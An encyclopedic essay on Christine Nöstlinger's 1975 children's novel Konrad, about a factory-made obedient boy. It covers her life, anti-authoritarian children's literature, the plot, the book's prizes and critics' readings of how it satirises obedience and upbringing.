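# Christine Nöstlinger's "Konrad" (Conrad: The Factory-Made Boy)

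## The novel, its author and its story

*Konrad oder Das Kind aus der Konservenbüchse* ("Konrad, or the Child from the Tin") is a 1975 comic novel for children by the Austrian writer Christine Nöstlinger. A factory makes a perfectly behaved seven-year-old boy, packs him in a tin and posts him to the wrong address. The woman who opens the tin does not value good behaviour, but she grows to love him, and when the factory demands him back, he has to learn to misbehave. The book is titled *Conrad: The Factory-Made Boy* in Britain and *Konrad* in the United States.

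### Christine Nöstlinger

Nöstlinger (1936–2018) came from a working-class family in Hernals, the seventeenth district of Vienna. Her father had been too poor to go to university and became a watchmaker. Fetz (1981), in *Christine Nostlinger, children's advocate and social critic*, a master's thesis on twelve of her books, writes that he was briefly imprisoned for socialist activities, was severely wounded in the Second World War and deserted at the end of it. Bouckaert-Ghesquiere, in the Dutch lexicon entry *Christine Nöstlinger*, says that the war and her good relationship with her father were the experiences of her youth that mattered most for her writing, and traces her sympathy for socialism to him. Her autobiographical novel *Maikäfer flieg!* (1973) is about a girl in Vienna as the war ends. Fetz thinks that what the girl learns about justice and obedience to authority also shaped Nöstlinger.

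Nöstlinger trained as a graphic artist and came to children's books more or less by accident. A journalist friend gave her one, she thought she could do better, and she wrote and illustrated *Die feuerrote Friederike* ("Fiery-Red Friederike", 1970). Fuchs recounts in *Christine Nöstlinger (1936–2018)*, a survey for teachers, that critics heard a new voice in the text but did not much care for the drawings. Within a couple of years other people were illustrating her books. By then she also had a champion in Hans-Joachim Gelberg, an editor who became one of her main publishers. They had met in 1969 at a conference in Urach where experts were agonising over comics, and found that they agreed. Gelberg describes this in a speech for her seventy-fifth birthday, printed in the journal issue that Seibert and Mairbäurl introduce in *Editorial* (2011). He adds that one publisher could not keep up with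 her and that she needed two, even three.

By Fuchs's count, Nöstlinger wrote more than 150 books, as well as radio plays, screenplays and opera texts. In *A reliably bad child-rearing influence*, the jury of the Astrid Lindgren Memorial Award, a Swedish prize, sorts the books into stories where something supernatural upsets an ordinary household, realistic novels about children with tired or quarrelling parents, and two novels drawn from her own childhood. *Konrad* belongs in the first group, although its impossible element is a boy made in a factory and delivered to an address, rather than anything magical.

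### Children's books against authority

From about 1968, some German-language writers began to side openly with children against adults who expected obedience without giving reasons. Their books are called anti-authoritarian children's literature, and Fetz says that Nöstlinger's work would be unthinkable without them. This literature began on the Marxist left. Organisers of the *Kinderläden*, the alternative nurseries that grew out of the West German protest movement, produced their own reading material for the children in their care, and two small left-wing publishers, Basis Verlag and Weismann Verlag, began publishing it.

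These people objected to the classics. In their view, Grimms' fairy tales show children submitting unconditionally to adults, and poor children leading pious lives of gratitude and sacrifice. They also thought that *Heidi* makes poverty look beautiful and that *Struwwelpeter*, the nineteenth-century picture book in which naughty children come to dreadful ends, ranks obedience above curiosity. They argued that such stories present the world as needing no change, so children brought up on them grow up resigned to it. The new books therefore had working-class heroes, blunt everyday speech and conflicts that only collective action, and ultimately revolution, could settle. Even their design rejected middle-class taste, and children helped to make some of them.

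Critics, some of them Marxists, soon objected that the books had little humour and appealed mainly to the children of left-wing intellectuals, hardly at all to the working-class children they were about. Critics also complained that the old labels had survived under new names, with the wicked wolf turned into a wicked landlord and the fairy-tale king into a capitalist. One critic feared that the books were educating children for a society they would never find.

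Despite this, the label sold books. Fetz recounts that in 1970 Walter and Elizabeth Scherf of the International Youth Library in Munich put on an exhibition of anti-authoritarian and socially critical children's books, with a one-page list that they assumed only a handful of specialists would use. By 1974 the list had grown to 176 titles, and provincial librarians were writing in to buy everything on it because they took it for a list of recommendations. Fetz concludes that by the middle of the decade "anti-authoritarian" was mostly a sales label, and that by 1977 the trend had largely passed.

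It left behind a milder kind of book, which Fetz calls "emancipatory". These books still show concern for children and outsiders but no longer follow a party line. They portray how society works more realistically and leave readers to think about possible solutions. Most of what Nöstlinger wrote in the 1970s is of this kind.

It is debatable how much of the change dates from 1968. The 2018 *Jahrbuch der Gesellschaft für Kinder- und Jugendliteraturforschung*, the yearbook of the German society for research on children's literature, notes that scholars have treated the year as a paradigm shift, while newer studies find the changes beginning in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Nöstlinger's case fits the earlier dating fairly well, since reviewers repeatedly compared her with Astrid Lindgren's *Pippi Longstocking*, whose heroine was already ignoring grown-ups in 1945.

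### From *Friederike* to *Konrad*

Nöstlinger's early fantasies use a form that German critics call the *phantastische Erzählung*. In this form, one strange thing enters the ordinary world of schools and stairwells, whereas a fairy tale takes place in a single world where anything is possible. Fetz thinks the form suits a writer with a social point to make, since the strange thing makes readers look again at the ordinary world around it. The early books also show Nöstlinger working out what purpose the strange thing should serve.

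In *Die feuerrote Friederike*, magic offers a way out. Other children torment Friederike because of her red hair. She tries changing it, then being extra good at everything, which only makes her classmates jealous, and finally she stays indoors. Her aunt teaches her a spell that makes her hair glow. Its words come from a jeer that Viennese children really shouted at redheads. In the end Friederike flies off with her aunt, the cat and a sacked postman to a country where nobody laughs at anyone and nobody gets richer than the rest. Nöstlinger evidently worried about this ending, and added a postscript pointing out that perhaps one person in a million has magic red hair, while thousands are treated as Friederike was. Fetz takes the need for a postscript as a sign that the story had not quite succeeded, which seems fair, since an ending that depends on magic hair offers little help to children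 without it.

In *Wir pfeifen auf den Gurkenkönig* (1972; in English *The Cucumber King*), a pompous little king shaped like a cucumber turns up in the Hogelmann family's kitchen after his subjects in the cellar have thrown him out. The father shouts, forbids the youth club and makes his children go on excursions in country costume. He takes to the king at once, and the rest of the family has to get rid of the king. The book won the German Youth Literature Prize in 1973, and critics have usually read it as a comedy about the end of the father's authority.

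*Von Fröschen und Gurken* (Boog-Kaminski, 2018) argues for a less cheerful reading. The king is a tyrant, but he also wants someone to feed him and share a bed with him, as a small child would, and the youngest Hogelmann finally wheels him out of the house in a doll's pram. Boog-Kaminski therefore sees the liberation as painful and contradictory, with some longing for the father mixed into the revolt. A detail noted by Fetz also supports this reading. The twelve-year-old narrator catches himself bullying his little brother exactly as his father bullies him, and remarks how easy it is to be mean, so Nöstlinger evidently thought that children could be bossy too.

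A third book, *Achtung! Vranek sieht ganz harmlos aus* ("Watch Out! Vranek Looks Quite Harmless", 1974), comes closer still to *Konrad*. A retired mathematics teacher rents a room in a family's flat and invents a machine that will let parents and teachers turn children into obedient puppets. He hopes to sell it to the minister of education. The children of the building set out to stop him, and eleven-year-old Lele does not tell her mother, because she suspects her mother has been waiting for such a machine. Fetz notes that if Vranek had his way, the world would be full of Konrads. In *Konrad*, published a year later, a method of making obedient children already works, and a factory produces them commercially.

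Nöstlinger later doubted the advice that books of this sort gave. Seibert and Mairbäurl report that around 1980 she read the psychoanalyst Alice Miller intensively and probably came to see that telling children to resist every kind of adult control does not necessarily do them good. Gelberg said more bluntly that publisher and author had believed, or thought they believed, that children's books could change something in the world, and that he no longer did. *Konrad* predates these doubts, though on its last page Nöstlinger already shows some caution about simply swapping good behaviour for bad.

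### The book and its plot

Traduki's *Konrad oder Das Kind aus der Konservenbüchse*, an entry in a database of translated literature, confirms that the German publisher Oetinger brought out the novel in 1975. Frantz Wittkamp illustrated it. Beltz's *Frantz Wittkamp*, a publisher's profile, describes him as a freelance graphic artist and winner of an Austrian State Prize. The text is short, ending on page 148 of the first edition. The novel has stayed in print in German, and Open Library's *Konrad* lists a 1999 dtv paperback for readers aged ten and over.

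The story begins with Berti Bartolotti, a fifty-five-year-old artist who lives alone, eating breakfast in a rocking chair. She gets through four cups of coffee, three rolls, two eggs and a good deal more, and because she rocks as she eats, much of it lands on her dressing gown. She hops on one leg until the crumbs fall out at the bottom, then orders herself to wash and start work, calling herself "dear child". Her mother and her husband, who left long ago, used to give her orders that way, and she has never learned to follow an instruction that doesn't start with those words. She smokes cigars and keeps goldfish in the bath. She is also so forgetful that she is used to surprises in the post, so the arrival of a large tin doesn't alarm her. Inside is an *Instantkind*, an instant child, which needs only the nutrient solution supplied with it to become a seven-year-old boy called Konrad.

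The factory that made Konrad has programmed him to be everything adults ask for, and he soon asks Berti what he is allowed to do, which hardly interests her. Her friend Egon, a conservative pharmacist with firm views about vitamins who sees her on Tuesdays and Thursdays, is delighted with the boy and appoints himself his father, uninvited. He also tells Berti that she will have to change her ways to be a proper mother. Konrad's teacher is equally pleased with him, but the other children cannot stand him because he will not fight or cheat, comes top of the class and takes his duties as class monitor seriously. His one ally of his own age is Kitti, the quick-tongued girl from the flat below, who protects him.

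The factory then discovers its mistake. Another couple had ordered Konrad as a model child, and the firm wants him back. By this time Berti loves him as her own son and Konrad does not want to go, so she, Egon and Kitti decide to change him so that the factory will no longer want him. Kitti takes charge of teaching him to behave badly. When the factory's men, dressed entirely in sky-blue, arrive with the couple, Konrad puts on such a display of bad behaviour that neither the factory nor the couple will take him. He stays with Berti, still unsure how he ought to behave from now on.

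The plot shows how far Nöstlinger had moved in the five years since *Friederike*. Konrad is as much an outsider at school as Friederike was, and like her he has tried being very good, with the same result. But instead of flying away as she does, he stays in Vienna, where two adults and a child from downstairs solve the problem with what they have to hand, and even stuffy Egon joins in. For this reason, Fetz places *Friederike* under imagination as escape and *Konrad* under imagination as liberation.

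### Prizes and standing

The warmest official praise came in 2003, when Nöstlinger was one of the first two winners of the Astrid Lindgren Memorial Award, which the Swedish government had created the year before. In its citation, the jury called her "a reliably bad child-rearing influence", meaning it as the highest compliment. In a longer essay, the jury members wrote that her masterpiece "is perhaps" *Konrad*, though they also placed her two autobiographical novels at the height of her work. Scholars have tended to prefer a different book. Bettina Kümmerling-Meibauer's 1999 lexicon of children's classics includes only two Austrian works among more than 500, Felix Salten's *Bambi* and Nöstlinger's *Wir pfeifen auf den Gurkenkönig*. Fuchs, however, chose *Konrad* as one of three books to represent Nöstlinger's whole career.

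The novel's own major prize is American. *Konrad* won the Mildred L. Batchelder Award in 1979, according to the American Library Association's *Franklin Watts, Inc*, the entry for the winning publisher. Fetz wrongly dates the award to 1977, the year the American edition appeared. The award honours the American publisher of an outstanding children's book translated from another language, so it formally went to Franklin Watts, for Anthea Bell's translation. The American Library Association's *ALSC Mildred L. Batchelder Award Winners* lists a second award for 1979, to Harcourt Brace Jovanovich for Jörg Steiner's *Rabbit Island*, and none for 1978.

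Nöstlinger received the Hans Christian Andersen Medal, the main international prize for children's writers, in 1984. The medal recognises an author's entire body of work, as Heidelberg University's *Hans Christian Andersen Medals* (2004) makes clear, but some summaries of the novel mistakenly credit the book with winning it.

Children seem to have liked the book, as did the adults who awarded it prizes. American schoolchildren voted *Konrad* one of their favourites for the 1978 "Classroom Choices", a list that the International Reading Association compiled each year from pupils' votes. In Britain, The Story Museum later picked it for its collection of 1001 stories, as a comedy for parents and children in which the child behaves perfectly and the mother is chaotic.

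## How Konrad's obedience works, and whom it mocks

Konrad does more than follow orders. He knows a long list of rules, is anxious to keep them, and feels ill when he or somebody else breaks one. The factory made him this way, and his training works smoothly as long as the adults around him agree about what a good boy is, but the adults in Berti's flat disagree.

### What the factory taught him

The rules cover nearly everything a child might do in a day. A boy of seven should look in the mirror only while washing his ears or brushing his teeth, so that he doesn't become vain. He may not have ice cream until he has finished his meat and vegetables, and Konrad also turns it down if he isn't sure it's healthy. He plays with one thing at a time to help his concentration. Another rule is that dolls are for girls. The factory even taught Konrad how to watch television, which Fetz takes as a hint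 that Nöstlinger thought watching television unnatural.

Konrad wants to do what he ought to do, unlike the many children who know they should finish their vegetables and still don't. He asks Berti which is his play corner and where he would be the least nuisance. He treats affection as a reward, letting people kiss him only if he has earned it. When Berti asks why he keeps wanting to know what he is allowed to do, he answers, in Anthea Bell's English, "That's how a boy of seven ought to behave." He gives no further reason and doesn't seem to think he needs one.

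Swear words make Konrad feel sick and lies give him stomach ache, as Fuchs notes in her list of his reactions. He explains that these are "guilt feelings" and that the factory does not let instant children out until they have learned them properly. Guilt is the cleverest part of the design because it works when nobody is watching. Konrad would get stomach ache from telling a lie even though Berti would hardly punish him for it.

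Konrad's reaction to a puppet show is harder to laugh at. Kasperl, the hero of German-language puppet shows, traditionally beats a crocodile with a stick while the children in the audience cheer. Konrad cries because the violence is unnecessary. Fuchs counts this among the marks of the perfectly brought-up child, and a seven-year-old too well behaved for a puppet show is certainly comic. But Konrad has broken no rule and has nothing to feel guilty about. He is sorry for the crocodile, or at least upset by the beating, so this reaction may not belong with the mirror and the vegetables, and the factory may have given him some real kindness along with the nonsense.

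Most of what readers learn about the training comes from Konrad's own remarks. When his classmates tease him, he doesn't know how to respond: "They didn't tell us about that in the factory." The "us" suggests that he had fellow pupils, and the complaint suggests that his teachers prepared him to please adults and gave little thought to other children. But the most important statement about the training is Berti's. When Konrad says that he can't be any different, she tells him that this is rubbish, because he was schooled to be that way in the factory's "finishing department", not produced that way. Werner Wintersteiner, a specialist in the teaching of German, quotes the passage in an essay that Pauldrach (2016) printed in *Schule in Literatur und Film*, a journal issue about schools in books and films. He interprets it as expressing Berti's faith that people can develop, and perhaps, indirectly,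 that society can too.

Berti has no inside knowledge of the factory, and she badly needs Konrad's obedience to have been taught rather than bred into him, since she is about to have Kitti retrain him. Still, the distinction matters for the whole satire. If she is right, Konrad is the same sort of creature as the children who read about him and has only had an extreme version of what happens to them. His stomach aches then show how far teaching can go.

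### Berti against Egon

Konrad is programmed on the assumption that somebody will be in charge, but Berti isn't much interested in that role. When he asks about the play corner, she doesn't understand the question because, as Wintersteiner puts it, she treats him as an adult with the same rights as herself. She thinks the word "good" is as bad as "steady" or "neat", and she also dislikes "sensible", "proper", "correct" and "housewife". She tells Konrad that if he keeps wondering what other people would do, he will end up just like them and won't be able to stand his own company.

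This is kindly meant but doesn't help him much. Fetz describes Konrad's first weeks in the flat as a time of guilt and confusion. In one of her examples, the factory has taught him never to listen to naughty songs and always to listen to his parents, but Berti sings naughty songs. Whatever he does, he will break a rule, and he has no other rule for deciding which matters more.

Egon would gladly make the decisions. Wintersteiner points out that Egon is good at the practical side of childcare, where Berti is hopeless, and that he pays "maintenance" for Konrad and thinks this entitles him to compete with her over the boy's upbringing. He also teaches Konrad before school starts. Konrad later recites to Berti what he has learned about Christmas, and asks whether he has got it right. He says that rich children get lots of presents, poor children fewer and very poor children none, and that Santa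 brings whatever presents there are because it is baby Jesus's birthday.

Konrad has repeated it faithfully, though a child used to asking questions would have questioned the part about the very poor children. Berti is furious. She tells him that Santa Claus and fairies don't exist, and that grown-ups make up such stories because fooling children makes them feel clever. Konrad has been told to listen to both parents, who now contradict each other about facts as well as rules.

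Konrad takes even Berti's attempts to loosen him up as orders. When she advises him to talk like ordinary children, he practises and produces a speech about a "crummy" top mark and a "dumb" assignment. "I can almost do it now," he reports. He can't tell ordinary talk from rudeness, and he works at being casual as conscientiously as he would at schoolwork. This is the book's best joke about obedience, and it introduces a problem that returns when Kitti starts her lessons, which is that a boy who does whatever he is told can also be told to misbehave.

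Berti does, however, persuade Konrad by argument on one subject. The factory taught Konrad that men protect women, so he is ashamed that Kitti protects him at school and asks whether he shouldn't be protecting her. Berti replies, "The important thing's for the person who needs protection to get it," which, according to Wintersteiner, changes his mind. Konrad will therefore sometimes give up a rule for a good reason, though here he asked for one only after the rule had embarrassed him.

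### Konrad at school

Konrad's obedience causes trouble at school, where he is given many orders. His classmates dislike him partly because they resent his coming top, but Wintersteiner adds two better reasons: the teachers keep holding him up as an example, and he tells on the other children. He does this without malice. The factory programmed him to be unable to lie, so he tells the truth even when it gets another child into trouble.

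Most adults would call Konrad's truthfulness a virtue, but most children would call this use of it sneaking, and he can't see that both might have a point. The factory didn't teach him loyalty to other children, presumably because the people who buy instant children don't ask for it. In *Konrad, das Kind aus der Konservenbüchse*, a teaching pack for their 2019 stage version, Surer and Grüter write that children want to please and to belong, but that what pleases parents and teachers doesn't necessarily please other children. They add that anyone who lives entirely by other people's needs will never get to know his true self.

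Kitti is the exception among the children. Wintersteiner says that she falls in love with Konrad, and Fuchs emphasises that her loyalty to him is unconditional. He doesn't have to earn it as he earns kisses. Fuchs also observes that Konrad can find out what he really wants only when he is in danger of losing this friendship. Until then he has asked what he may do and where he should sit. Other people can answer those questions, but neither Egon nor the factory can tell him whether he wants to keep Kitti. He discovers this before the factory demands him back, so when he has to fight for his place in Vienna, he already knows of something there that he wants for himself.

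Konrad's school is old-fashioned and, according to Fuchs, mainly hands on standard knowledge. For alternatives, she points to Nöstlinger's later books. In *Der Hund kommt* ("The Dog Is Coming", 1987), a retired dog whom people mistake for a supply teacher lets the class decide what to learn and how. The children still do arithmetic, working out how much paint a schoolhouse needs and how much sourdough goes with thirteen kilos of rye flour. Wintersteiner compares the dog with Berti because both are amateurs who turn out to be better at bringing up children than the professionals. Konrad's teacher is portrayed less favourably, since her delight in him helps to make his life miserable.

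### What the satire attacks

Fuchs reads the novel as a humorous criticism of what parents expect of their children, and most of the scenes support this reading. Konrad is the child parents would get if all their requests were met at once, a boy who worries about ice cream and can't sit through a puppet show. Surer and Grüter qualify this by saying he is a dream child only for the narrow-minded parents the factory programmed him for. Berti finds his announcements about proper behaviour shocking and at times annoying.

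Fetz thinks Nöstlinger was aiming at more than parents. In her view, Konrad is the adults' flattering picture of themselves, imposed on a child, while Berti is more childlike than he is. This role reversal leads young readers to question the rules for children and then to ask whether those rules make sense for adults. Thomson (1984), in *May We Recommend… Christine Nostlinger*, an introduction for British readers, also finds the fun in the reversal. Fetz also equates the factory with society. Berti breaks nearly all its rules and is by far the most attractive adult in the book, whereas Kitti's parents behave impeccably and are dull, unimaginative and too strict with their daughter.

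The strongest evidence for this wider reading, which Fetz does not use, is that Berti still needs to hear "dear child" before she will do anything. Her mother and her husband trained her to need it, with no factory involved. Thomson remarks that Nöstlinger's mothers fight to keep their personalities much as the children do, and Berti has to fight for hers again when Egon tries to turn her into a proper mother. Wintersteiner accordingly counts Egon's presumption towards her among the book's targets, along with authoritarian ideas about bringing up children.

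The tin, the nutrient solution and the finishing department suggest that the factory doesn't simply stand for society. The jury of the Astrid Lindgren Memorial Award took these details more literally, and wrote that the book ridicules the uniformity of industrialism as well as child-rearing. The factory's men look uniform in their sky-blue outfits, and Fetz contrasts them with Berti, who changes her clothes and make-up to suit her mood and likes red best. Konrad also talks about "a boy of seven" as if one specification covered all boys of that age.

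The factory makes children to order, and a different customer could presumably have asked for something else, so "uniformity" is perhaps not quite the right word. The jokes about business are sharper when they concern buying and selling. The couple who ordered Konrad come to collect him as their property, and when he turns out to be dreadful they decide to get a dog instead. Fetz connects this with the Viennese reputation for disliking children and doting on dogs. The couple also behave like dissatisfied shoppers who wanted something well trained in the house and will accept a dog as a substitute.

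Nöstlinger had made the same point about customers a year earlier in *Achtung! Vranek sieht ganz harmlos aus*. Vranek promises that his machine will let even distant relatives and unpopular teachers "program" the young as they wish. As Fetz observes, he would be no great danger if nobody wanted to buy it. Lele says that her mother never does what she would really like to do, only what "one" should do, and that she has no idea who this "one" is. A person like that is an ideal customer for Vranek, and would be for Konrad's manufacturers too. The factory can sell obedient children because respectable people want them, so the satire of industry is also a satire of parents.

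Critics have often called Nöstlinger an anti-pedagogue, and she was proud of the label. Ekkehard von Braunmühl's *Antipädagogik*, whose subtitle proposes abolishing education altogether, was published in 1975, the same year as *Konrad*. Wintersteiner thinks the label is misleading, because a writer who attacks bad upbringing so passionately plainly has ideas about good upbringing. *Konrad* supports his view, since Berti rejects nearly everything the factory taught the boy but still tells him what she thinks is true about Christmas and about who deserves protection.

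### Designer babies and self-optimisation

Later readers have found newer targets for the satire. Fuchs says the book now also raises the question of the genetically designed child, although its main subject is behaviour. Surer and Grüter think it has lost none of its relevance in an age of self-optimisation, helicopter parents and arguments about designer babies. They mention the pressure to get good marks from the very start, and say social media make the demand for flawlessness worse.

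The comparison with designer babies works well for the order form, since the couple choose a child in advance, expect him to match the description and regard him as faulty when he doesn't. It works less well for Konrad himself if Berti is right that his goodness comes from schooling. Parents who want to select a child's genes hope to settle something before upbringing begins, whereas the factory evidently needed a training department. Helicopter parents are a closer match, and Egon resembles them, with his vitamins and his lessons before term starts. Self-optimisation fits only loosely, because Konrad works hard on himself but isn't trying to get ahead of anyone, and coming top of the class brings him nothing he wants.

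The story takes on these new meanings easily partly because it is a fantasy. A realistic novel about a strict Viennese household in 1975 would have dated faster. Wintersteiner argues that the impossible elements in Nöstlinger's books remove some of the period colour, so readers forty years later can still find the stories close to their own time.

Critics have also compared Konrad with older artificial beings. Fetz calls the novel a Frankenstein fantasy in reverse, since the creature is perfect, at least by adult standards. The reversal goes a little further than she takes it, because Frankenstein runs away from his creature, while Konrad's makers want him back. Fuchs suggests reading the book with *Pinocchio*, Carlo Collodi's story of a wooden puppet who must learn to be good before he can become a real boy. Konrad is already good and has to learn to misbehave. In Nöstlinger's own version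 of Collodi's story, *Der neue Pinocchio* (1988), Fuchs says, even the puppet is innocent and sympathetic, and he responds to the society around him and slowly finds his way in it.

### Is the target too easy?

The mockery could seem rather unfair, since hardly any parent wants a child who refuses kisses he hasn't earned, and an opinion that nobody holds is easy to defeat. Fuchs agrees that the main characters are caricatures, but argues that they exaggerate in opposite directions. Egon is an extreme version of the conservative father, and Berti is an equally extreme rejection of the traditional mother. In Fuchs's view, children can therefore compare both with what they know from home without having to accept either as correct.

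This defence is stronger because Berti isn't always right. Wintersteiner insists that she is neither an ideal mother nor a model for children. She often forgets Konrad's most basic needs, and her carelessness sometimes amounts to neglect, though unintentionally. Egon's fussing about vitamins looks less silly in comparison. Surer and Grüter, whose play includes a quarrel about where Konrad should live, ask school classes whether he might have been well off with Egon, and what would have been better or worse there. That is a fair question about the novel too. Thomson similarly finds that Nöstlinger's books in general are anti-authoritarian but keep the idea that adults have responsibilities.

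The objection holds for some of the minor characters. Thomson calls the couple who come for Konrad "very disagreeable", and the critics' accounts don't suggest that they are anything else. Kitti's parents have the role of dull adults. Nobody in the book argues for good behaviour as a sensible parent might, by saying that people who don't shout or lie are easier to live with. The nearest thing to such an argument is Konrad himself. He is friendly and truthful and feels sorry for crocodiles, and Berti comes to love him while he is still perfectly behaved.

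## How Konrad learns to misbehave, and what the ending means

Kitti tries to change Konrad before the factory asks for him back, but she fails. She finds it hard to have a friend whom everybody hates. She tells him that he should have whispered the answer to the boy beside him during the arithmetic test, and that he shouldn't write down the names of children who leave the classroom. Konrad replies that he doesn't act this way because he wants to, so she asks him to try for her sake.

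Konrad gets his chance in a gym lesson. The class wants to swing on the rings, the teacher wants everyone to walk along upturned benches, and the children sit down on the floor in protest. Konrad sits down with them. Then the teacher says she hadn't expected this of him. In Nöstlinger's *Конрад, або Дитина з бляшанки*, the Ukrainian translation of the novel, he wants to stay where he is, but it is as if somebody had taken hold of him and lifted him. He walks along the bench while the others hiss that he is a strike-breaker. Their punishment is to run in circles for ten minutes, and he watches with tears in his eyes. He already wants to do something the factory wouldn't like, but he can't yet do it.

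### The recall

The factory's demand arrives by registered post in a thick blue envelope. Berti, who never opens letters from the tax office either, suggests burning it, but Kitti reads it aloud. The firm explains that it sent Berti the wrong goods because of a computer error. She had ordered two memory blocks, which it no longer makes. She must get the boy ready at once so that the service department can take him to his real parents, the couple who ordered him. The firm adds that its children remain its property for life and that parents only have them on loan, like telephones. It says that protests are useless and that going to court is out of the question.

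Berti half accepts this. She says Konrad doesn't belong to her, she can't cook, she wears too much make-up and Egon thinks she is a bad mother. Konrad jumps up and shouts, louder than he ever has, that she is his mother and a good one. He still wants to follow the rules, though. He suggests writing the factory a polite letter and warns that he can't take part in anything forbidden. Berti therefore orders him into the bedroom, reminding him that he has learned to obey his mother, so that she and Kitti can plot without him.

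Kitti first tells her own mother that Konrad has disappeared, and her mother promptly tells a neighbour. Then Kitti and Berti roll Konrad up in the rug from under the rocking chair and carry him to a dry-cleaner's next door to Egon's pharmacy. They ask the price, say it is too high, leave by the back door and ring at the pharmacy's back door. Konrad, dusty and coughing, goes up a spiral staircase to Egon's flat and settles down with an encyclopedia. Berti takes the rug back to the cleaner's and hands it in after all.

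That evening she explains the rest of the plan. The factory is looking for a good, obedient boy, so they must change Konrad until his makers don't recognise him. Egon asks whether she wants to dye Konrad's hair. Instead, she has Konrad name the opposites of "obedient", "quiet", "polite" and several other words, and tells Egon that the boy must become all of these opposites.

They have little time. The next morning a small man dressed in sky blue comes to Berti's door with a new tin, this one with a screw top, and she tells him that the goods ran away three days ago. That evening three more men with silver pistols in their belts climb down from the roof to her kitchen window and find an exercise book containing Konrad's homework from the day before. By the following day a woman posing as a school inspector has got Egon's address from Kitti's mother.

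### Kitti's lessons

Before Kitti starts teaching Konrad to misbehave, she explains her theory of education to him. Adults praise children for doing something good and scold or ignore them for doing something bad. She will do the reverse and, because they are in a hurry, she will also use extraordinary measures.

Kitti uses a pin to teach Konrad to say rude words. He first says that he doesn't know any, then admits that he has picked some up from a boy who insults him. But his throat closes when he tries to say them. Kitti tells him to alternate a polite phrase with an insult, "dear lady" and "blockhead" in the Ukrainian version. She pricks him after every "dear lady" and kisses him on the cheek after every "blockhead", and within ten minutes he has lost all desire to say "dear lady". For his first exam he has to telephone a stranger. He sweats and apologises to the man who answers, but when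 Kitti holds the pin in front of Konrad's nose, he calls the man a blockhead.

Next Kitti gives Konrad chalk to draw on Egon's walls. Konrad objects that Egon won't like it. Kitti tells him to think instead about which flowers he would like to draw, and while showing her the sort of stem he has in mind, he accidentally draws a green line on the wall. He is horrified, and she pops a peppermint, his favourite sweet, into his mouth. By six o'clock he has eaten the whole box and covered every stretch of wall that has no picture on it. He also calls Egon a blockhead three times. Kitti whispers to Egon that he must praise Konrad or all her work will be wasted, and in the hardest moment of his life, Egon says that he is proud of him.

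On the second afternoon Kitti pretends to be deaf, so Konrad has to write down his question about how Berti is, using a chewed pencil and dirty paper. She won't answer until his handwriting is ugly enough, which takes nine attempts. She drowns out his nice songs with a rusty cowbell and joins in when he sings rude ones. Finally she makes him cut the tassels off Egon's black silk tablecloth. Along the first side he groans over every tassel, as though somebody were holding his hands. By the fourth side it is a game to him, and he giggles that it is snowing black as he throws the tassels out of the window.

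Fuchs calls this a radical re-education and mentions Kitti's kisses as the reward. Readers are likely to remember the kisses, but much of the re-education depends on the pin and the cowbell.

### The confrontation

On the third morning people in sky-blue surround the pharmacy. Kitti skips school, though she doesn't like missing it, and begins what she calls an accelerated programme. Konrad practises watering Egon's bedroom carpet. In the shop below, the lamps swing, the bottles rattle on the shelves and a damp patch spreads across the ceiling, while Egon tells the caretaker that he has a carpenter upstairs. At half past ten the director of the factory arrives with the couple, both dressed in grey. One of his men clears out the customers by warning of an epidemic.

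The director thinks he doesn't need to go upstairs, because his factory children obey him as soon as he speaks. He calls Konrad seven times, but Konrad doesn't come. When the visitors force their way to the foot of the staircase, Konrad slides down the banister feet first into the woman's stomach and, still truthful, tells her that unfortunately he did it on purpose. He threatens to cut off the husband's moustache, sings, and orders raspberry pudding with spinach. Kitti throws it down from the landing and explains that this is how they always eat.

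The couple give up their claim in disgust. The director, with pudding on one lens of his glasses and spinach on the other, decides this boy cannot have come from his firm. When Konrad asks what will happen to him, the director says he never wants to see him again. Nobody from the factory concedes that a child can't be property. Konrad goes free because he no longer matches the product description. If he had stayed as he was, the factory would still have wanted him back, however much he wanted to live with Berti.

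### Disguise, programming or choice

Berti plans the retraining as a disguise, and Konrad finds it a strain to keep up. When the visitors have gone, he sits down on a crate of powdered baby milk, pale and exhausted, and says how hard it was. He has been behaving like a factory child with every quality reversed, as Berti's list of opposites requires. That makes sense if he is hiding from the factory, but much less if he is learning to be normal. Thomson, however, writes that he has to behave "like an ordinary boy" to save himself, and Ng, in the 2012 review *The Factory Made Boy by Christine Nostlinger*, similarly thinks that Berti and Kitti make him more like a normal child. Yet ordinary children in the book don't flood bedrooms, and Kitti herself hardly ever lies, at least until the factory comes after her friend.

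Berti also wears a disguise, though a much simpler one. To visit Konrad unnoticed, she washes off her make-up and puts on a grey cardigan that Egon once gave her for Christmas. People she knows don't give her a glance, and Egon says that he likes her today. She feels like a faded hen and puts her make-up back on before dawn. Konrad can't simply pretend to be rude. If he could, Kitti wouldn't have needed the pin. She had to change him before he could deceive anybody, and it isn't clear that the change will wear off.

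This makes the lessons look very much like a second programming. Fetz describes them as "deprogramming" and as a reversal of the rewards and punishments that adults usually use. The second description is more exact, because Kitti trains Konrad in new habits as well as removing old ones.

Konrad comes to avoid polite words because they hurt, much as he used to avoid lies because they gave him a stomach ache. His obedience also helps Kitti throughout, since he repeats the words, dials the number and picks up the scissors because she tells him to.

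However, Kitti tells Konrad what she is going to do and why, and he agrees for the sake of something he wants. Nothing suggests that anyone at the factory asked him. Her methods are also easier to escape than guilt, because the kisses and peppermints stop when she goes home.

Konrad made it clear that he wanted to stay with Berti before the lessons began. When Egon invited the boy to live with him, Konrad couldn't say what was right, because nobody at the factory had foreseen such family circumstances. Berti told him to listen to his heart, but he loved them both. She then coaxed Egon into saying that he would keep Kitti away from the boy. Konrad turned white and said he felt that he wanted to stay with his mother. Berti's trick was hardly fair to Egon, but the wish was Konrad's own, and he repeated it when the factory's letter came.

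Kitti's lessons therefore didn't make him want to stay, but they seem to have helped him act on that wish. In the gym, he got up off the floor after one reproachful remark from a teacher. In the pharmacy, the man whose firm made him calls seven times, and Konrad comes down when it suits him. He has also begun to enjoy himself. He finds that the lullaby about a rhinoceros father and a camel mother is a lovely song, and sings it with Kitti ten times. This may just be relief that the cowbell has stopped. The green flower stem is better evidence of enjoyment, because he drew it before he had received a single peppermint.

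### The last dialogue

After the visitors leave, Kitti tells Konrad he was wonderful and rewards him again, with a kiss on the mouth. He then asks, "Muß ich jetzt immer so sein?" ("Do I always have to be like this now?"). Egon cries, "Gott bewahre!" ("Heaven forbid!"). Konrad asks whether he has to go back to how he was before, and Berti gives the same answer.

Both questions contain the word *muß*, "must". Konrad has just defied the director of the factory, and he immediately asks his family for instructions. He also assumes he can be only what the factory wanted or the opposite. "Heaven forbid" rules out both, but leaves unclear whether the adults object to the behaviour or to his having to behave in any particular way.

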